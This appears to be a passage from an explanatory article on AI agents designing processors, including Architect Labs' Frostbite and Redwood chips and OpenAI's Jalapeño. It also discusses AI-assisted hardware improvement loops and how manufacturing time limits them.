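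Some of these limits are disappearing quickly. In March 2026, Verkor considered it "critical" to have experienced architects guide its system, partly because the system reasoned poorly about architecture and needed a very precise specification. By May, the company reported that a rebuilt system with newer models had largely overcome both problems. Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's November work includes designing a RISC-V core from a specification, the task that had made VerCore a landmark eight months earlier.

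Sankaralingam is probably right about searches with a clear score and a reliable simulator, where AI already beats expert designs by useful margins. Human architects have a larger advantage in deciding what to build and whether to trust the score, though nothing about processors guarantees that this advantage will last.

### What Frostbite adds

In the other projects, people chose the kind of machine and, for CPUs, an existing instruction set. Frostbite's agents chose interaction nets as the model of computation, designed an instruction set for that model and then built the processor. Architect Labs wanted to know whether AI could discover an architecture and not just implement one.

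The extra freedom brings a chance of much larger gains. OpenAI's best result for AMD was a 14% improvement, while Frostbite's average advantage in performance per watt is 359%. But AMD's product was already highly optimised, and Frostbite's lead is simulated and over a modest core. A new kind of machine also lacks the tools and tests that come with an established standard. VerCore's agent could use Spike, existing compilers and decades of test programs, while a mistake in Frostbite's instruction set may go unnoticed until somebody writes a program that exposes it.

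People still decided that the agents should design a general-purpose processor, and they chose the programs used to judge it. In the terms of *What the Architect Owns*, Architect Labs fixed much less than the other teams but kept the architect's job.

### AI that designs the hardware it runs on

Architect Labs wants to use AI to design better hardware for AI, which would then help design the next generation. Its funding announcement in June already had a section headed "Closing the loop between hardware and AI". The company tried a small version of this with Redwood by running the language model Qwen on the FPGA and asking it to help improve the accelerator. According to 半导体行业观察, the model found ways to improve the circuits' timing and the low-level software. *Redwood* calls this "an early step toward recursive self-improvement".

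芯智讯's *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Ebrahim Hussain, the company's chief executive, also describes the work as very early. Hussain hopes to extend it to larger models. The company's agent system has done the main design work for Redwood and Frostbite so far, and there is no sign that it runs on either chip.

OpenAI is closer to a complete loop on an industrial scale, because its models improved Jalapeño, which is designed to run such models. A 10% smaller matrix unit makes them slightly cheaper to run, so OpenAI can afford slightly more design experiments. However, the next round may save less because the easiest savings are gone.

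Manufacturing also slows the loop. Redwood's FPGA version can change every two days, which would allow about 180 rounds of improvement in a year. A real chip spends months in the factory. If manufacturing and testing took four of Jalapeño's nine months, an AI that could design its successor instantly would still produce at most three generations a year.
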